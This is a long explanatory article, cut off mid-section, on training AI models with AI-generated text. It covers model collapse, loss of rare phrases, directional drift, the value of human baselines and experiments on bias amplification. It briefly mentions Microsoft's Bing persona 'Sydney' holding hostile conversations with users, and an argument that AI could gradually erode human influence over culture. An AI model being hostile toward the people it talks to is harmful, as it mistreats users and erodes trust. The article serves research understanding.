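# Training AI on a culture already shaped by AI, and whether clean human reference points remain

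## How AI output returns to training data, and what a human baseline is for

Recursive training, the training of an AI model on data that includes the output of earlier models, has become hard to avoid. According to *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026), the first large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learned largely from text written by people. Since ChatGPT's public release on 30 November 2022, AI-written text has appeared in places that used to have none, and developers gather new training data from those places.

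The return of AI output to training data raises a technical concern, that models trained on it get worse, and a cultural one. People read what models write, copy it and pick up its habits. If new models then learn from those people, tastes and values could change without anyone choosing it, and too little material from outside the loop might remain to detect the change. Such material is a human baseline, meaning a body of AI-independent human expression or behaviour against which one can measure change.

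### How a model learns from text

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides training into pre-training and post-training in its public notice on model training. For pre-training, developers gather a very large amount of text and split it into tokens, short chunks that are often only a few characters long. The model predicts each token from the ones before it. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a slightly higher probability. Over trillions of these predictions, the model mostly learns patterns, such as which words tend to follow one another and which tend to appear together.

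After pre-training, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers make it a better one through post-training. They fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of examples of good answers. Human reviewers also rate several answers to the same prompt, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they rated highly.

Pre-training makes a model more likely to produce what is common in its data, and post-training then deliberately shifts its output towards answers that reviewers found helpful, clear and safe. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews evidence that training on human ratings also reduces variety of style. A chatbot's output is therefore not a representative sample of human writing, even if the chatbot learned from human writing alone.

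### Four routes back into the data

Parts of the loop are now on public record. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the summaries are mainly meant to let people pursue copyright or privacy claims. They also help with tracking synthetic text (text that a model produced), though they were not designed for it.

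The most obvious route for AI output into training data is the web crawl, in which a program copies public pages. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) dates the company's own crawl from about March 2013 to May 2026. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives a crawl period of March 2024 to July 2026, so Anthropic's crawler fetched every page after ChatGPT's release, though many of the pages must be older than that. Both companies also use Common Crawl, a public repository of web copies. It is hard to measure how much of the recent web is AI-written, and filtering is difficult because, as *Learning from Synthetic Data* points out, nobody can be certain where any single example came from.

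Developers also deliberately add synthetic text to training data. OpenAI names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated training data for GPT-6 Astra, which makes the training recursive. The company also uses specialised models to add data in languages and subjects where suitable material is scarce, so model output may make up its largest share of the data in those areas. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 also lists synthetic data from other models as part of the training data. None of these documents states how much of the training data is synthetic.

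*It's All Training* (2026) shows how far deliberate training on synthetic text can go. It describes a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens generated from 58,000 Wikipedia articles, or nearly 1.4 million synthetic tokens per article, and meant for every stage of training. Still, developers have more control over this route than any other, since they know which text is synthetic and can check it before use.

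That knowledge disappears once people handle the text. If someone asks a chatbot for a product review, changes two sentences and posts it under their own name, neither "human" nor "synthetic" really fits the result, and a crawler will collect it along with everything else. Chat logs also mix human and AI text. Both companies train on some of their users' conversations, subject to consent or opt-outs, and Anthropic may add data from its employees' use of unreleased models.

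Finally, people can take up a model's habits and then write without its help. Sourati and colleagues describe model output as being reabsorbed into human discourse. They suggest that even people who only read AI text may be affected, because people tend to match the tone of what they are answering. The research they cite for this tendency is from 2014, so it supports the mechanism but does not measure the effect of today's chatbots. If the effect is real, filtering out AI text would not remove the affected writing. Even a perfect AI detector (a classifier that estimates from linguistic patterns whether AI wrote or edited a text) would correctly classify it as human. The writing would still fail as a baseline because it is no longer independent of AI.

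### Variety, direction and perplexity

Suppose an office sends 1,000 emails, of which 500 end in "Best regards", 300 in "Thanks", 150 in "Cheers", 49 in "Yours faithfully" and one in "Toodle-pip". These sign-offs and their shares form a distribution. The rare ones, such as "Toodle-pip", are its tail.

If a model learns these shares exactly and writes 1,000 new emails, there is a 37 per cent probability that, by chance alone, none of them will contain "Toodle-pip". If none do, and the next model learns only from those emails, the phrase is lost permanently. Each round of training, writing and training again is called a generation. Variance loss is the shrinking of variety over generations, with rare things disappearing first.

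Directional drift is a movement of the average. Suppose reviewers like warmth, and over several generations "Thanks" climbs to 500 while "Best regards" falls to 300. The office has as many sign-offs as before, spread just as widely, but its typical email has become warmer. Variety can also shrink while average formality hardly moves, as when the stiff "Yours faithfully" and the flippant "Toodle-pip" both vanish. Finding one of these effects therefore does not show the other. Sourati and colleagues think that language models produce both at once. In their account, the narrowing runs towards the norms of English-speaking, well-off populations in rich countries rather than towards a neutral middle.

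Many experiments in this field report perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a given text. If a model gives "Cheers" a probability of 0.15, its perplexity at that point is 1/0.15, or about 6.7. For "Toodle-pip", at one in a thousand, it is 1,000. For a whole text of N tokens one takes the geometric mean of these values:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token, in view of the tokens before it. Lower means more predictable, which is not always better. A text that has lost its tail is easier to predict, so low perplexity on model-written text can be a symptom of variance loss. Rising perplexity on human text means that the model is losing its grip on how people write. The number tells a reader very little without the name of the text on which the researchers measured it.

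### Why it might matter that people carry culture

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), gives the fullest account of the cultural worry. It describes a slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture, rather than a sudden seizure of power by an AI system. People exert some of that influence explicitly, such as by voting and choosing what to buy. The rest arises because all three have always needed people to function.

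Applied to culture, the argument is roughly that AI weakens a limit on how harmful culture can become. Songs, customs, slogans and creeds compete for attention and survive by spreading. Until now they could spread only through people, who made them, remembered them, passed them on and chose among them. A creed that ruined all its followers would have no one left to spread it, although cults and war fever show that this reliance on people never guaranteed that culture would be good for anyone. AI systems can now write songs, recommend them, summarise them for others and, increasingly, serve as their audience. As AI systems take over these roles, a cultural form can flourish while doing less and less for people.

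Recursive training is one part of this process. AI output goes back into training data, so a trait can pass from one model to the next with little help from people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that became notorious in early 2023 for strange and hostile conversations. People published the transcripts and wrote about them at length, and later models could learn the character from that material.

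According to this argument, even if successive models kept all their variety and wrote better each year, they could still move culture away from what people need. The argument concerns incentives and dependence. It does not establish that this is happening, or how strongly any actual generation of models influences the culture around it.

### Three jobs for a human baseline

People who say that clean human data is running out may have any of three losses in mind.

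One risk is the loss of human text as a training ingredient. In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026), researchers repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on about a million tokens per round. The output degenerated when all of the text came from the previous round's model, but not when they mixed in a modest portion of real Wikipedia text. Human text used for this purpose has to add variety that the model lacks, but it need not be old, have a known date, or be typical of anybody. For instance, OpenAI works with experienced professionals to create examples of real-world knowledge work. These may be excellent training material, but they don't show how the public's language has changed.

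A baseline can also be used to measure change. To find out whether people have begun to favour a certain word, a researcher needs a reliably dated sample that is free of AI influence and comparable with a sample from today. The sample can be small. A few million words of old letters would be a negligible part of a training set of more than ten trillion tokens, the size that both OpenAI and Anthropic report, but they could be enough to establish how often people used the word in 2015. Measurement can also fail while human sources remain plentiful. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) cites work in which synthetic survey respondents pass the standard quality checks at high rates, so a survey may no longer be reaching people even though there are still plenty to ask.

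The hardest job for a baseline is to serve as a standard for judging whether a change is good. Even a perfect archive could prove that sign-offs have become warmer since 2021 without giving any reason to prefer the emails of 2021. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) describes how people's existing beliefs and norms filter what they will accept next, so that every state of a culture is shaped by earlier ones. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty, that culture shapes the preferences people would use to judge it. No year therefore offers a neutral reference point. But people can still make judgements without an archive. For example, a parent who reads a chatbot's cruel advice to a child can tell that it is bad without data from earlier years.

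### Three claims to test

The worry about a self-reinforcing culture combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim that models lose variety when trained on AI output is the easiest to test in the laboratory, because researchers can repeat the training for many generations and count what disappears. The result is hard to apply to commercial training, where developers keep adding human text and select the synthetic text they use.

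The claim that models push culture in a particular direction matters more to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues than the loss of variety does. Supporting it requires evidence that the average moves consistently, both in model output and among people. An experiment in which a bias grows from model to model shows this only for model output.

Guilbeault and colleagues warn that people living with the degradation may be unable to see it. They cite experiments by Glickman and Sharot (2025) in which repeated exchanges with an AI system made people's judgements more biased without their realising that the AI had played a part. They add that researchers now describe culture with the same tools that companies use to influence it, so a precise description of a culture's current state becomes less useful for predicting how it will change.

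Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the main reason to doubt that people would simply go along with the changes. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues count only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out conflict, organised opposition and the human tendency to resist when pushed. That seems right as a criticism of the scenario. But he also holds that people respond more to their interpretation of events than to the events themselves. If so, opposition can start from a rumour or a bad experience, without any baseline. Somebody still needs a working way to measure cultural change if that opposition is to target changes that have really taken place.

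## Language models trained on their own output

Much of the alarm about recursive training goes back to an experiment in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a small language model on a set of texts, had it generate a replacement set, trained the next model on that set, and repeated the process for nine generations. They released a preprint in 2023, and *Nature* published the work in July 2024.

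The researchers started with OPT-125m, a language model that Meta had pre-trained. It has 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by commercial standards. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and its perplexity on the test articles fell from 115 to 34. They then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens, gave the model each block as a prompt and collected the next 64 tokens it wrote. They fine-tuned the next model on this artificial dataset, which was as large as the original. They ran the whole chain five times with different random seeds.

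In one arm of the experiment, they kept no original text after the first model and trained each model for five passes through its data. They reported that perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points, and the scores on their chart lie between about 35 and 60. In the other arm, they gave each new generation a random 10 per cent of the original text and trained it for ten passes. The scores stayed between about 32 and 42, which they call minor degradation. Because the arms also differ in training length, the comparison does not show exactly how much the 10 per cent contributed.

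Even the worst of these models predicted Wikipedia text much better than OPT-125m did before fine-tuning. The text they generated looks worse than their scores. When given a passage about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model wrote muddled sentences about Perpendicular Revival architecture, the fifth-generation model listed languages, and the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

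Shumailov and colleagues also used the first model to measure how predictable the later models' text was. Most of that text became easier to predict, which is a sign of variance loss. A small part became so hard to predict that the first model would almost never have produced it, and the researchers regard these passages as errors that build up from one generation to the next. This makes variety harder to measure, because rare human phrases and machine errors are both improbable text.

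Some of the narrowing may come from how the researchers generated the text. They used a five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at every step. This search will leave out unusual phrases even if the model has learned them. To test whether repetition was the cause, the researchers penalised the models for repeating themselves. Perplexity doubled, and the models remained at least as prone to collapse.

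### Where the errors come from

Shumailov and colleagues name three sources of error. The main one is statistical approximation error, which arises because every sample is finite. "Toodle-pip", the sign-off that occurs once in 1,000 emails, may be missing from the next 1,000 by chance. This error would disappear with an infinite sample.

Functional expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the shape of its data. For example, a model that can only produce a single bell curve will misrepresent measurements that cluster around two peaks, however much data it has. Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure, for instance from a bias in how training adjusts the parameters or from the choice of what training rewards. It would remain even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

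These errors can compound or partly cancel. A more flexible model may fit the true distribution better, but also the noise. For culture, the learning procedure deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a biased procedure will probably err in the same direction in every generation, while sampling errors are random.

### The simplest case

Sampling error alone is enough to destroy variety, and a bell curve shows how. Take a normal distribution with variance σ², the average squared distance from the mean. Draw n values from it and fit a new normal distribution by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those n values most probable. The fitted mean is the average of the sample, and the fitted variance is the average squared distance from that average. Since the sample average lies in the middle of its own sample, these distances come out slightly too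 short. The expected value of the fitted variance is

E[σ̂²] = (1 − 1/n) × σ²

Now draw n new values from the fitted curve, fit again, and repeat. After t generations the expected variance is

E[σ²ₜ] = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ × σ²₀

With n = 100, each generation loses 1 per cent of the remaining variance, so about 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰) is left after 100 generations. With n = 10,000, about 99 per cent would be left.

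Shumailov and colleagues prove their theorem for a corrected variance estimate, which divides by n − 1 instead of n and so removes the systematic loss. The expected variance then stays constant, yet they prove that the variance goes to zero with probability one. Both are true because a few chains with enormous variance keep the average constant while the variance of a typical chain shrinks. For n = 100, a typical chain keeps only about 36 per cent of its initial variance after 100 generations.

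The mean also moves, and in the maximum-likelihood version it is typically about 0.8 of an original standard deviation (the square root of the variance) from its starting point by generation 100. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes recursive training in general as a random walk of this kind, whose outcome depends mainly on how the sample size changes over the generations. Over a thousand runs, the mean moves left about as often as right. But a culture goes through the process only once, so people inside it might not be able to tell a random walk from a push in one direction.

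Similarly, if all 1,000 office emails in each round come from a model trained on the previous round's emails, eventually only one sign-off is left. Each sign-off's chance of being the one left equals its share at the start, which is 50 per cent for "Best regards" and one in a thousand for "Toodle-pip".

Reaching that end takes a very long time, but rare phrases disappear early. "Toodle-pip" has a 37 per cent chance of having disappeared after one generation and about an 84 per cent chance after ten. "Yours faithfully", which starts in 49 emails, is almost certain to survive all ten. A bigger office would not change this much, because a phrase's survival depends mainly on how many times it occurs, not on the size of the collection. A phrase that occurs once in a million emails has the same 37 per cent chance of vanishing from the next million.

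### What changes when the old data stays

All these calculations assume that each generation's data replaces the old. On the real web, old pages mostly stay up as new ones arrive. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared replacement with accumulation, in which each generation's data is added to all the earlier data.

They worked out the difference for linear regression, which predicts a number y as a weighted sum of d inputs. The first model learns from T real examples, whose y-values contain random noise with variance σ². The model then produces T new y-values for the same inputs, with fresh noise of the same size, and the next model learns from those. The error is the expected squared gap between the model's predictions and the true relationship. For the k-th generation it is

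replacement: error = C × k

accumulation: error = C × (1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/k²) ≤ C × π²/6

where C = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

If each generation's training data replaces the earlier data, the hundredth model's error is 100 times the first model's. If the data accumulates instead, the multiple is about 1.63 and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

The squares come from how the pool grows. In generation k the newest batch makes up only 1/k of all the data, so its noise can shift the fit only 1/k as far as it would if the batch stood alone. The error is a squared quantity, so the batch's contribution shrinks to 1/k². These contributions add up to a finite total because each one after the first is less than 1/(k−1) − 1/k. When these differences are added, each term cancels part of the next, so their total never exceeds 1. Including the first contribution, which is 1, the whole sum is less than 2,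 and its exact limit is π²/6.

This protection depends on keeping the old data, not just on having a larger pool. In a variant, each generation trains on as much data as under accumulation, but all of it comes fresh from the latest model. The contributions are 1/k instead of 1/k², and their sum grows slowly but without limit.

Accumulation also rescues the bell curve. In generation k the variance now shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/(nk²) instead of 1 − 1/n. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, prove that the expected variance settles at

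σ²₀ × sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

For n = 100, accumulating data keeps the expected variance at about 98 per cent of the original indefinitely, whereas replacing the data each generation leaves 37 per cent after 100 generations. Accumulation also moves the mean only about 0.13 of a standard deviation from its starting point.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested the idea on language models with 9 to 125 million parameters. In each generation, they pre-trained a new model from scratch on TinyStories, a dataset of short stories at a kindergarten reading level, or on data that included earlier models' output. The models got steadily worse at predicting the original kind of story when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to that data, and some then improved. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the experiment supports keeping the first dataset, whoever wrote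 it, but doesn't show whether human text has any special value.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with images is more worrying for variety. They trained a series of image models on photographs of faces, and under replacement the models ended up generating nearly the same face every time. Accumulation slowed the decline considerably. The generated faces still differed along major lines such as gender, but they no longer seemed to show glasses or accessories. The researchers count this as a success for accumulation, and it is one by their measure of average error, but not by how well it preserved details such as glasses.

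### A fixed training budget

If each model trains on all the data accumulated so far, the hundredth has to train on a hundred times as much as the first, which may require more computing power than is available. Kazdan and colleagues therefore kept all the data but trained each model on a random sample of constant size, in five settings ranging from bell curves to small language models.

The decline was slow. Errors on real data were higher than under full accumulation but lower than under replacement, and they usually levelled off. Kazdan and colleagues conclude that model collapse is unlikely, especially since people keep producing new data and engineers filter out poor text, neither of which their experiments included.

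With a fixed training budget, if every generation adds the same amount of text to the pool, only a hundredth of the hundredth model's training sample comes from the original collection. A phrase that occurred once in that collection then has about a 1 per cent chance of being in the sample. Under replacement the phrase would be gone, but here it is still in the pool, so a developer who noticed the loss could put it back.

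Kazdan and colleagues also tested how useful real data is when synthetic data is available. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on different mixtures of the two. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding some synthetic ones helped. With more than that, adding synthetic examples almost always hurt performance, and a purely real dataset could beat a mixed one that contained ten times as many real examples. The result comes from fine-tuning for one task and may not apply to pre-training, but it suggests that developers may sometimes have to remove synthetic text as well as keep human text.

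### Eight things that people call model collapse

Researchers have applied the term "model collapse" to rising error, shrinking variance, the loss of rare phrases and the drift into irrelevant text. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 publications on the subject and found eight definitions, some of which contradict one another.

| "Model collapse" means that | What it would mean for culture |
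|---|---|
| average error on real data rises catastrophically | Little, since people would stop using the model |
| average error rises at all | Hard to say, since the rise may come from anything |
| average error grows without limit | Little, for the same reason as a catastrophic rise |
| variance shrinks towards zero | Near-total loss of variety |
| more data helps less than it should | Mainly a problem for developers |
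| whole kinds of data vanish or blur together | Loss of a dialect, genre or tradition |
| rare data vanishes | Loss of unusual words, styles and ideas |
| models produce things that real data never contained | Invented material that people might take up |

Whether an experiment shows collapse can depend on the definition of collapse. In one image experiment from 2023, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues interpreted the same chart as showing that collapse was avoided, since the error had stopped rising.

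Schaeffer and colleagues apply this criticism to the OPT-125m experiment too. On their reading of the preprint, perplexity rose, fell again and settled at 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's. The loss of 20 to 28 points given in *Nature* would be 59 to 82 per cent on a base of 34, so the two accounts do not quite agree, but in neither did the error grow without limit. In their view, the experiment shows collapse only in the sense that later models produced text the original would never have produced. They also note that the main result of the bell-curve theorem, that the distance from the original distribution grows without limit, is due to the wandering mean. The tails do shrink, but this adds only a bounded amount to the distance.

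Schaeffer and colleagues argue more broadly that the frightening versions of collapse depend on conditions that nobody meets in practice. Developers use more computing power and more data with each model, they filter better, and old data stays available alongside the new. The early papers mostly assumed that all earlier data disappears after every round. Schaeffer and colleagues also calculate that, in the sign-off kind of model, the number of generations before total collapse grows in proportion to the amount of data. With roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, they estimate that people could train trillions of models before noticing any effect.

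That is convincing for total collapse, but it doesn't show that rare phrases will survive, because their survival depends on how often they occur and hardly at all on how much other text surrounds them. The reassuring theorems are mostly about average error. Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that average error will stay under control but that models will lose rare data and some whole kinds of data, to an extent that nobody can yet estimate. They expect the harm to fall disproportionately on smaller groups. They also note that nobody has connected the definitions of collapse based on variety to the different ways in which data can accumulate.

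Schaeffer is an author of all three papers that defend accumulation, so they represent one research group's position. Other theorists are more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1 per cent of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grows. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, show that error grows exponentially in recursive training without enough real data. These results are compatible with the finding that accumulation keeps error bounded, because a model can stop improving without getting worse, and an original dataset that stays in the training data may count as enough real data.

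The definitions based on average error are the least useful for culture. If recursive training made models useless, people would abandon them and the loop would end. The models that could change a culture are those that stay good enough for everybody to keep using while unusual material disappears from their output unnoticed.

### One data point from outside

Caswell (2026), in *The internet is full of AI slop*, told a general readership that even tiny amounts of human data might keep AI from degrading itself, with the next ChatGPT in the headline. A theorem of that kind does exist. Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, show that a single data point from outside can prevent collapse. They prove it for exponential families, a class of fairly simple statistical models in which the probability of an observation s has the form

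f(s) = exp( Σ θₐφₐ(s) ) / Z

Here each φₐ is a feature of the observation, each θₐ is a weight the model learns, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The class includes the normal distribution and the Poisson distribution, which describes counts such as the number of emails per hour. It also includes the Ising model, which physicists use to model large numbers of two-way switches that influence one another.

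Fitting such a model by maximum likelihood amounts to matching the average of each feature in the data. If the model then trains only on its own output, the expected average in the next round equals the average in this one. Similarly, a gambler's expected fortune stays constant in a fair game, but if the total stake is limited, the gambler eventually wins or loses everything and the game ends. The model likewise ends in a state where all the data points share the same value of each feature.

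In the cases that Jangjoo and colleagues work out, adding one observation from the true source in every round of retraining is enough to keep the model from getting stuck, even if it also trains on an almost unlimited number of its own outputs. The observation has to be added every round, though the phrase "a single data point" can suggest that once is enough. A single point among a billion outputs has very little influence, but having that many outputs also makes the random error in each round very small. The point's influence and the variance of the random error shrink at the same rate as the number of outputs grows, so neither overwhelms the other.

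The theorem guarantees that the model avoids collapse, but the model can still be far from the truth at any given time. Suppose the true average is 8 emails per hour and the model is a Poisson distribution. If each round includes one outside observation, the formula that Jangjoo and colleagues derive implies that the model's average fluctuates around 8 indefinitely, with a standard deviation of 2. More synthetic data would not bring the average closer to 8.

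The office example again shows the difference between avoiding collapse and keeping variety. If one outside email arrives per round, drawn at random from the original 1,000, "Toodle-pip" comes back on average once in 1,000 rounds, and each time it has a 37 per cent chance of vanishing in the next round. The office will never be permanently stuck with a single sign-off, but the rare ones will be missing most of the time.

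Jangjoo and colleagues are cautious about applying their proof to large language models, which have far more parameters and work in a very different regime from the classical statistics it assumes. They find that a prior, a built-in preference for some parameter values over others, can also prevent collapse, though not in every model. With a Poisson distribution and the prior they tried, the average still fell to zero until they added outside data. They also suggest that a prior brings out biases in the algorithm or the model's design. Using one to prevent variance loss could therefore introduce directional drift, with the model settling at a point determined by its designers' assumptions.

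*AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) describes a 2026 study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* that addresses the problem by changing what training rewards. The researchers noticed that models assign very high confidence to extremely predictable passages, which ordinary training keeps reinforcing even though they teach the models little. Their method, truncated cross-entropy, gives less weight to predictions about which the model is already overconfident, so more of the training goes into less predictable text. Models trained this way tolerated a share of synthetic data more than 2.3 times as high before showing signs of collapse.

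The method delays collapse but does not prevent it, and it can protect only what is still in the data. It may also protect the accumulated mistakes of earlier models, because both these and unusual human writing can be hard to predict, and a rule based on confidence alone cannot distinguish them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives real human data as the standard remedy. It also cites evidence that models are more fragile when their synthetic data comes from few sources, which is relevant because commercial models learn from one another's text as well as their own.

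### Why variety can shrink without collapse

Average error is a poor measure of how well a model preserves rare expressions, because they hardly affect the average. A model that has learned the office's sign-offs perfectly has a perplexity of about 3.15 on them. Suppose a later model gives "Toodle-pip" a probability of one in 100 million instead of one in a thousand, and is otherwise accurate. It will almost never produce the phrase, yet its perplexity rises only to about 3.18, an increase of 1 per cent that any small improvement elsewhere would offset. Across a whole language, thousands of unusual expressions could disappear while the developers' measurements of average error steadily improved.

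Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a model's expected error on all real data can stay stable while its expected error on the improbable part of that data gets worse. A researcher could catch this by testing the model on rare material separately. That test requires a collection of text in which somebody has established what people used to write and how often, which the model's own output cannot provide.

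Directional drift is a further problem, and the bounds on error offer less protection against it than they seem to. The noise in the analysis by Gerstgrasser and colleagues is as likely to push one way as the other. Suppose instead that each model's text is always slightly warmer than the text it learned from, by an amount b, perhaps because reviewers reward warmth. Under replacement the shifts simply add up, to 99b by the hundredth generation. Under accumulation the new text is 1/k of the pool in generation k and moves the average by b/k. The total after a hundred generations is

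b × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) ≈ 4.2b

This is much less than 99b. But the sum of 1/k, unlike the sum of 1/k², has no upper limit, so accumulation slows a consistent push but never stops it. Researchers working with political news and biographies have seen biases grow even while they kept collapse under control.

A steady supply of new human text limits how far the average can move, provided the people writing it don't change their style. If they supply half of every new batch, the average can never move by more than b in total, and if they supply a tenth, it can move by up to 9b. If they gradually adopt the warmer style themselves, the limit moves too.

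## Political news and biographies: bias that grows over generations

A word can become rare by chance or because something in the loop selects against it. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) separates these causes with a model simple enough to solve exactly. In the model, simple programs read a shared body of public text, learn which word tends to follow each short run of words, and write new text that replaces part of the old.

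If the programs copy neutrally, a word's expected share in the next round equals its share in this one, and only chance can change it. A word of frequency p is missing from a new batch of M words with probability

(1 − p)^M

A word that should occur once in the batch has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing at all, the same chance "Toodle-pip" had of vanishing from the office, although nothing in the process is biased against the word. Riis calls this "drift", the population geneticists' term for random change, and counts directional change as selection.

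Selection moves the expected share itself. Suppose a turn of phrase has a share of 1 per cent, and in every generation something about how people choose, publish or train multiplies its odds by 1.1. The odds start at 1 to 99. After 50 generations they are

1.1⁵⁰ / 99 ≈ 1.19

which is a share of about 54 per cent. Under neutral copying, with a million words per round, the same phrase would almost certainly still be within 0.2 percentage points of where it started.

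Variety does not have to shrink as the bias grows. If the phrase has only one alternative, the text becomes more varied for the first 48 generations, because two forms in equal use are more varied than one form with a rare exception. A researcher who measured only variety over those generations would report an improvement.

### Publishing what is usual and publishing what is good

Riis also lets the programs look several words ahead before they publish, and compares two rules for what enters the public text. Under the descriptive rule, the programs publish whatever they generate, so what they publish reflects the existing statistics. The text gradually loses every pattern longer than the programs' short memory. Looking ahead eventually brings no benefit, because the text has nothing left that a program without lookahead would miss.

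Under the normative rule, texts are selected for publication by quality, correctness or novelty. If meeting the standard requires structure that a short memory could not produce, that structure survives indefinitely. Riis proves this for rules under which texts that narrowly miss the standard still have some chance of publication.

Requiring computer code to pass a test is a clear case of a normative rule. But Riis warns that with open-ended prose, selection may reinforce whatever social or editorial preferences already favoured. In a demonstration on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, a filter against dead ends let a three-word model keep its full memory for longer but made its text more repetitive. Filters also discard failed attempts, which a later learner may need if it is to learn how to find a proof rather than copy a finished one.

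Riis does not claim that today's language models work like these programs. The model is mainly useful for showing that "recursive training" has no single effect on culture. The outcome depends on what people and programs select for, and a standard that preserves complexity can still move culture in a direction that few people would choose.

### Ten generations of political news

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, looked for directional drift in an actual language model, OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019). They fine-tuned it on a politically balanced set of real US news articles and had it write synthetic ones. They then fine-tuned the next version on the synthetic articles and repeated the process through Generation 10. A classifier labelled each article as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning.

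Before any fine-tuning, GPT-2 already had a slant, with 46.8 per cent of its articles right-leaning, 47.9 per cent centrist and about 5 per cent left-leaning. Fine-tuning on balanced data did not correct this. With one of the three methods of generating text, 54.5 per cent of the first fine-tuned model's articles were right-leaning. After Generation 2, the right-leaning share rose significantly with all three methods.

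The researchers followed one NBC News article through the chain. The original criticised Donald Trump's position on immigration and described the dilemma behind it. Generation 0 dropped the criticism and replaced "undocumented immigrants" with "illegal immigrants". Generation 4 repeatedly called Trump "a man of action" and attributed one of his executive orders to Barack Obama. By Generation 10, the text was mostly the words "the president".

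This example both supports and weakens the finding. The change of wording in Generation 0 is a real political shift in readable prose. By Generation 4, the text was repetitive and confused, but the classifier rated it 99.5 per cent likely to be right-leaning. A classifier has to label even gibberish, so part of the measured bias in later generations may reflect which phrases the model kept repeating rather than a coherent slant.

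Wang and colleagues also ran a simulation with almost no sampling error. On a political scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), the original model's output averages 0.6, and the new data, 100,000 points, average 0.5. Each successive model is trained with more weight on the data points that were more probable under the previous model. The averages of the first three models are 0.571, 0.583 and 0.591, approaching 0.6, and the spread falls by more than half over the same three models. Without the extra weight, the average stays at 0.5. The simulation therefore shows that this weighting can pull the average toward the original model's without sampling error, but the researchers built the weighting in, so the simulation cannot establish that fine-tuning weights data in this way.

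### Two conclusions about the remedies

The researchers tried three remedies. One was deliberate overfitting, with 25 passes through the data instead of five. It reduced the bias in early generations but not in later ones, and it made the text worse. The other two were accumulation and preservation. Preservation puts a random 10 per cent of the real articles into each round.

In their first preprint, from October 2024, Wang, Wu and colleagues reported that preservation and accumulation worked well against both the bias and the decline in quality, and even reduced the bias. But *Bias Amplification*, the version published in December 2025, concludes that the bias keeps growing even when these remedies hold off collapse.

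The published conclusion is the one to rely on, but it is narrower than it sounds because it rests on a variant of the experiment that used only centrist articles. In the main experiment, preservation and accumulation still reduced the bias. The difference fits a warning in the first preprint that these remedies may fail if the original data are one-sided. Training on old human text keeps a model close to whatever slant that text has.

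Wang and colleagues also argue that bias and collapse have different causes inside the model. They checked which of GPT-2's 9,216 neurons changed with the bias and which with the quality of the text across 66 fine-tuned versions of the model. In the first preprint, the weights of 553 neurons changed with the bias and those of only one changed with quality. In the last preprint, 389 neurons changed with both, close to the roughly 364 expected by chance, so the overlap is no evidence of a shared mechanism. But many things change steadily from one generation to the next in such a series, so a correlation is weak evidence that a neuron causes anything. The better reason to treat bias and collapse as separate is that one can occur without the other, as in the simulation.

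### Nurses, professors and a gap that grows

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, make the stronger claim that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. If so, developers who wait for those signs would notice the bias too late.

They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and 27,752 real biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. After a first round of training on the real biographies, the model generated synthetic ones, and the researchers trained it on those for five more rounds. In the seeded arm, the model continued from the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so people had written almost half of the text. In the few-shot arm, the prompt contained three complete examples, and the model generated a new biography from the beginning.

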